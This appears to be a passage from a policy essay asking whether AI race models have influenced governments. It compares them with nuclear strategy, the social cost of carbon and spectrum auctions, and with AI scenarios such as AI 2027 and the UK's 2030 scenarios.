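The political climate then changed quickly enough to provide a partial test. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The same month, according to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

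Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

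If rivalry had been the main obstacle, officials should now be more interested in models of mutual restraint, but it is too early to tell whether they are. The public statements are general, and none depends on a model. Economists have responded to the politicians and company heads. Fudenberg and Koh's paper on pacing, dated 24 September, begins with Amodei's proposal, so the proposal prompted interest in the model rather than the reverse.

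The statements also don't show which game the rivals are playing, because a company head or a president has reason to endorse joint restraint in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. How they act once they expect the other side to hold back would be much better evidence.

Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of the pacing proposals, including the writer Cory Doctorow, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. In the Oxford model, however, having fewer competitors often reduces the risk of disaster, so shielding those companies from competition could be part of how intervention lowers that risk.

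That November, the United States discussed guardrails with China and also restricted Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad. The two policies may be compatible, since a government might negotiate from a stronger position if it can withhold something the other side wants. But the restrictions could also convince China that the United States intends to win rather than share control. They might increase both the American lead and Chinese enmity, which have opposite effects on safety in the Oxford model.

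If the guardrails ever include a limit on development, negotiators will probably consider training compute first, because it is one of the few things that inspectors from both countries could check. They would then have to decide how much hidden computing power could exist before the agreement failed. Fudenberg and Koh did model a similar question, asking how long a firm can race in secret before its rival notices.

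## Models and scenarios that did reach policymakers

Some formal models have changed government decisions, even though many officials see little use in them. The best-known cases are nuclear strategy, the price US agencies put on carbon emissions, and the radio frequency auctions that began in 1994. Comparing these models with AI race models can help show which of the proposed obstacles matters most. People in government have also read written scenarios about AI.

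### Nuclear strategy

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in January 1950 and had two colleagues play it 100 times. Theory predicted that the players would never cooperate, but both cooperated in 60 rounds.

RAND's most influential early advice used no game theory. The Air Force had asked for help choosing overseas bases, and a team under Albert Wohlstetter compared four ways to station its bombers, estimating the cost of each and how many bombers would survive a Soviet attack. Bombers overseas would be near their targets but also near Soviet airfields. The team recommended keeping them in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling, and the Air Force largely followed this advice. The Air Force could measure or at least estimate the inputs, such as distances, fuel and construction costs.

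Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent a year at RAND in 1958 and 1959, studied how a country can make a threat believable, or reassure a rival that it won't strike first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he showed how two countries that both prefer peace could go to war because each fears the other is about to attack.

In a simplified version, a country loses *a* if it strikes first, because some enemy weapons survive to retaliate, and *b* if it is struck first. If it thinks its rival will strike with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is *pb*, so it strikes when *p* is above *a*/*b*. With invented values of 30 for *a* and 100 for *b*, any suspicion above 30% is enough to start a war. If both sides move their missiles to places where an attack can't destroy them, *a* might rise to 80, which would raise the threshold to 80%. A country can therefore be safer when its enemy's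 weapons are well protected. This conclusion was surprising, and a defence ministry could act on it without estimating *a*, *b* or *p*.

Schelling did reach senior officials. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a short paper by Schelling on the use of nuclear weapons in bargaining, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy reported that it had made a deep impression. Schelling was also among those who proposed a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed in 1963 to set up. But the Berlin paper made its argument in words, and the case for a hotline does not depend on game theory. Schelling had also published many of his ideas about commitment in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), before he studied game theory closely.

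Other strategists and historians have doubted that the mathematics mattered much. Bernard Brodie, a leading RAND strategist, wrote in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959) that the refinements of game theory were of little direct use, though the theory was a valuable reminder that an opponent will react. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), the historian Bruce Kuklick argued that civilian strategists mostly justified what politicians already wanted to do. The dates give this some support, since the US Navy began its Polaris programme, which hid missiles in submarines, in 1956, four years before Schelling's book.

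Access to officials did not guarantee a useful answer either. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that in 1964 the Pentagon official John McNaughton asked his friend Schelling what the United States could make North Vietnam do by bombing it. They could not think of anything that North Vietnam could do, that Americans could see it doing, and that it could not simply undo once the bombing stopped.

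The closest precedent for AI race models is probably a mid-1960s project for which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired about ten game theorists, including John Harsanyi and Robert Aumann, who both later won Nobel prizes. Harsanyi recalled that each side in arms talks knew its own position fairly well but knew much less about the other's. Trying to represent this mathematically helped him develop the theory of games with incomplete information, which most AI race models about secrecy now use. Despite its value to game theory, the project seems to have had little effect on the arms treaties of the time.

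The nuclear case is therefore weaker evidence for the influence of game theory than people often assume. Policymakers used the study of bomber bases directly, but that study was a different kind of research from game theory. Schelling's influence was mostly conceptual, which fits the praise some officials gave him in the 2011 survey.

### A price for carbon

Integrated assessment models combine a simple model of the climate with a model of the economy. To calculate the social cost of carbon, an economist runs such a model twice, the second time with one extra ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. The extra ton makes the world slightly warmer for centuries, which slightly reduces economic output. The economist converts each year's loss into its value today and adds up the results:

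social cost of carbon = sum over all future years t of (extra damage in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t.

The discount rate, r, measures how much less a loss counts for each year it lies in the future. At a rate of 5%, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $0.76 today. At 3% it counts as $5.20, and at 2% as $13.80.

US federal agencies needed this number because presidents have required them since 1981 to compare the costs and benefits of major new regulations. An agency that wanted to limit emissions could put the cost to industry in dollars but had no agreed figure for the benefit to the climate. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected fuel economy standards for light trucks because the government had given no value to the reduction in carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

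Agencies have used estimates of the social cost of carbon since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In 2010 a working group from several agencies averaged the results of three integrated assessment models and chose a central figure of $21 a ton, using a discount rate of 3%. The figure was about $5 at a rate of 5% and about $35 at 2.5%.

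Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, called these models "close to useless" for analysing policy in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He argued that modellers chose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, although it had a huge effect on the results, and that they had invented the formulas for damage. In the 2013 version of DICE, one of the three models, warming of T degrees Celsius costs about 0.267 × T² per cent of world output. This gives 2.4% for three degrees and 9.6% for six, but nobody has seen what six degrees of warming does to a modern economy, and the data don't show that damage grows with the square of temperature. Pindyck's most serious complaint was that the models gave no information about the chance of a climate catastrophe, which might matter more than everything else in them.

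Nearly all of this applies to AI race models, which also depend on invented payoffs and an unknown probability of catastrophe. Yet agencies used the carbon models in dozens of regulations. The models' defenders had a good reply to Pindyck: an agency that refused to choose a number would in effect be choosing zero. Race modellers can't make the same reply, because an agency can publish an AI regulation without putting a number on enmity.

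Weak calibration made the social cost of carbon easy to change. President Trump disbanded the working group in 2017, but in the same order he acknowledged that agencies would have to keep putting a price on emissions, as *OIRA works quietly on updating social cost of carbon* reported at the time. Officials then counted only damage within the United States and raised the discount rate, which reduced the figure to between $1 and $7 a ton. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency used lower discount rates and newer research, and arrived at $190.

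The second Trump administration has almost stopped using the number. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the working group again, and that May the White House issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), which tells agencies to limit their analysis of greenhouse gas emissions. The guidance revoked the $190 figure except where a statute plainly requires agencies to price emissions, according to *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025). Argus Media reported that, under the guidance, such cases will be "few to none" and even then agencies should do the minimum and count only domestic effects. In September 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency also repealed part of the 2024 carbon standards for power plants, which it had justified partly with the $190 figure. Opponents sued three days later, according to *Environmental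 agencies sue over EPA pollution rule roll back* (Rowe, 2026).

The White House cited the uncertainty of the estimates as one of its reasons, so poor calibration can eventually count against a model. But the estimates had been just as uncertain when officials adopted them, and the administration also wanted more oil and gas production, so its objection looks at least partly like what Weiss called tactical use.

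### Selling the airwaves

Until the 1990s the US Federal Communications Commission gave away licences to use radio frequencies, first through hearings and later by lottery. In 1989 a group that had won the right to run a mobile phone service on Cape Cod sold that right to a telephone company for $41 million. In August 1993 Congress authorised the commission to auction licences and gave it 210 days to write the rules.

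An auction is a game, and economists had studied auctions mathematically for decades. The commission asked for proposals, and several telephone companies hired game theorists to write theirs. The main design came from Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson of Stanford University, who worked for Pacific Bell, and from Preston McAfee, who worked for AirTouch. Under their design, all the licences go on sale at once. In each round, companies can bid on any of them, and the commission then publishes the highest bids. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bids. A company that bids on too little loses the right to bid on as much later, so it can't wait to see what others do before bidding.

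Each part of the design deals with a problem theorists had analysed. A licence for one region is often worth more to a company that also holds the licence for the region next door. If the commission sold the licences one at a time, companies would have to guess the price of the second when bidding for the first. Bidders also risk the "winner's curse", in which the company that most overestimates a licence's value wins it and loses money. Open rounds let each company learn from its rivals' bids, so it can bid with less fear of overpaying.

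Officials had seen the results of a badly designed auction. In 1990 New Zealand sold licences by sealed bids, with each winner paying the second-highest bid, and one company that offered NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6.

The commission could also test its auction rule, which nobody can do with an AI race model. Charles Plott's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology tested the design and the software on volunteers. The commission then held a fairly small auction in July 1994, in which ten licences sold for $617 million after 47 rounds. A sale that began that December under much the same rules raised about $7 billion.

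The commission didn't need to know what any licence was worth, because the companies' bids would show that. Milgrom and Wilson had to understand how bidders would behave under different rules, but they didn't have to estimate the bidders' payoffs. The Han group's pledges work a little like this, since a developer's willingness to promise to be safe gives others some information that a regulator would otherwise have to find out.

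Some scholars think that economists have exaggerated the role of theory. The philosopher Francesco Guala pointed out in *Building Economic Machines* (2001) that no theorem covered an auction as complicated as the real one, so the designers also relied on experiments and judgement. The theorists were working for companies that wanted to buy licences, which may have influenced their advice. Good bidding rules also couldn't ensure that winners paid. In 1996 NextWave won many licences that the government had offered on credit, and then failed to pay. Still, the commission made unusually direct use of research by adopting a rule that game theorists had written.

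### Scenarios about AI

Scenarios have reached officials without any of these advantages. Ahead of the Bletchley summit, the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and departments, produced five scenarios for 2030. It worked quickly and may have missed some evidence, according to its report *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which it made public only in April 2025.

The office began with five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI will be and how much countries will cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible ones until 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. In one, "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than many people expected. In another, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", an AI system may have become so capable that nobody can evaluate it fully. The scenarios leave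 out new British policies so that officials can add a proposed policy to each and work out how it would perform.

Officials across government have used these scenarios widely, according to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's June update. The office is describing its own product, though, and officials can test a policy against a scenario without changing the policy. The update adds AI's effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty and describes five new scenarios. In the most extreme, "Take-Off", developers neglect safety because they are racing. The central idea of the race models therefore reached British policy planners as part of a story.

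The office did not estimate how likely any scenario was. It argued that some uncertainty about AI can't be removed by collecting data or calculating probabilities, and that scenarios help officials find policies that work in several futures. A race modeller could say much the same about a model that shows results for many parameter values. But an official can read a scenario and discuss it with colleagues from other departments in an hour or two, without knowing what an equilibrium is.

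*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, had a more senior reader. Published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), it describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research while the United States and China compete. It has two endings, a slowdown and a race. Unlike the British scenarios, it was meant to be accurate, but it describes only one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

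Vice President Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes two opposing readings of this answer. Gyges, a critic of the scenario, thought that it had completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously and had mostly taught its readers to fear China. A commenter replied that American officials usually want to beat China at every new technology, so it was impressive that Vance had not dismissed a pause immediately.

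Vance's answer is weak evidence for or against influence, since he had already played down worries about safety at the Paris summit that February. But race models address the problem he described, and its solution depends on whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Vance came to the problem after reading a story, and a model could have helped him tell these two games apart.

The scenario's specific prediction also left it open to criticism. By January 2026 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed back his estimate of when AI would be able to write code autonomously, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The change annoyed the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, according to *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry.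 Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction and complained that national policy had come to depend on it. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the AI Action Plan, which was supposed to speed up AI development, because the scenario's race ending is a disaster.

The group kept its access to officials after revising its date. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a recommendation rather than a forecast. The plan includes an international deal with a verified slowdown by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On 30 September, as he recounts in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested that reducing this to something like 10% would slow their race considerably. Senators could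 turn this limit into a rule much more easily than a value for enmity, because companies already measure how they use their computing power.

RAND now uses scenarios with officials too. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants included senior government officials, whereas the organisers of Intelligence Rising listed no games held for governments.

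### Which obstacle matters

The table compares these cases with AI race models.

| Case | Named client | Decision awaiting an input | Measurable parameters | Usable output | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bomber bases, 1950s | US Air Force | Where to station bombers | Mostly | A recommended plan | Direct use |
| Schelling's work | Occasionally, as in 1961 | Sometimes | No | Ideas and advice in words | Mostly conceptual use |
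| Arms control games, 1960s | US disarmament agency | What to offer in arms talks | No | Mostly theorems | Little visible use |
| Social cost of carbon | US regulators | Whether a rule's benefits justify its costs | Only partly | Dollars per ton | Direct use, now almost ended |
| Spectrum auctions | US communications regulator | How to sell licences | Bidders supply the values | A set of rules | Direct use |
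| UK AI scenarios | UK departments | No single decision | Not needed | Five stories for testing policies | Reportedly wide use |
| *AI 2027* | None | None | Mostly judgements | A story with dates | Senior readers, no clear effect |
| AI race models | None for most | None | Mostly not | Thresholds and general advice | A few citations |

Whether a model's parameters could be measured does not explain well which models influenced policy. Regulators used the social cost of carbon for years although some of its most important inputs were arbitrary. The auction designers did not have to measure what companies were willing to pay, because the auctions let companies reveal it themselves. But measurement may matter more when nobody is obliged to use a model. The arms control games had unknown parameters and no law required their use, so officials could ignore them as easily as a race model.

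In all three cases of clear direct use, a client had a decision to make and could apply the output directly to it. The arms control project suggests that a client alone isn't enough. The disarmament agency paid for the research and had negotiations to prepare for, but its negotiators couldn't derive a number of missiles from a theorem about repeated games. By contrast, the officials behind the compute controls needed a limit they could write into a rule, and they used chip speed.

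The auction case also makes it less likely that the movement of researchers into government reduced the race models' influence. Evan Kwerel, an economist at the communications commission, understood the theorists' proposals and argued for them inside the agency. A former race modeller in a government post could do the same if the government faced a decision that a race model could inform. An agreement to limit training compute might require such a decision, since negotiators would have to settle how often to inspect data centres.

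These comparisons can suggest causes but can't prove them. There are only a few cases, and most are well known because somebody used the research. Agencies have probably paid for many models that had a client, a decision and a usable output but still changed nothing. Few people would have written about those. The features in the table also tend to occur together, since a client who needs a number usually asks for one. A better test would take every model that one agency commissioned over a decade, including the forgotten ones, and check which ones its officials used.
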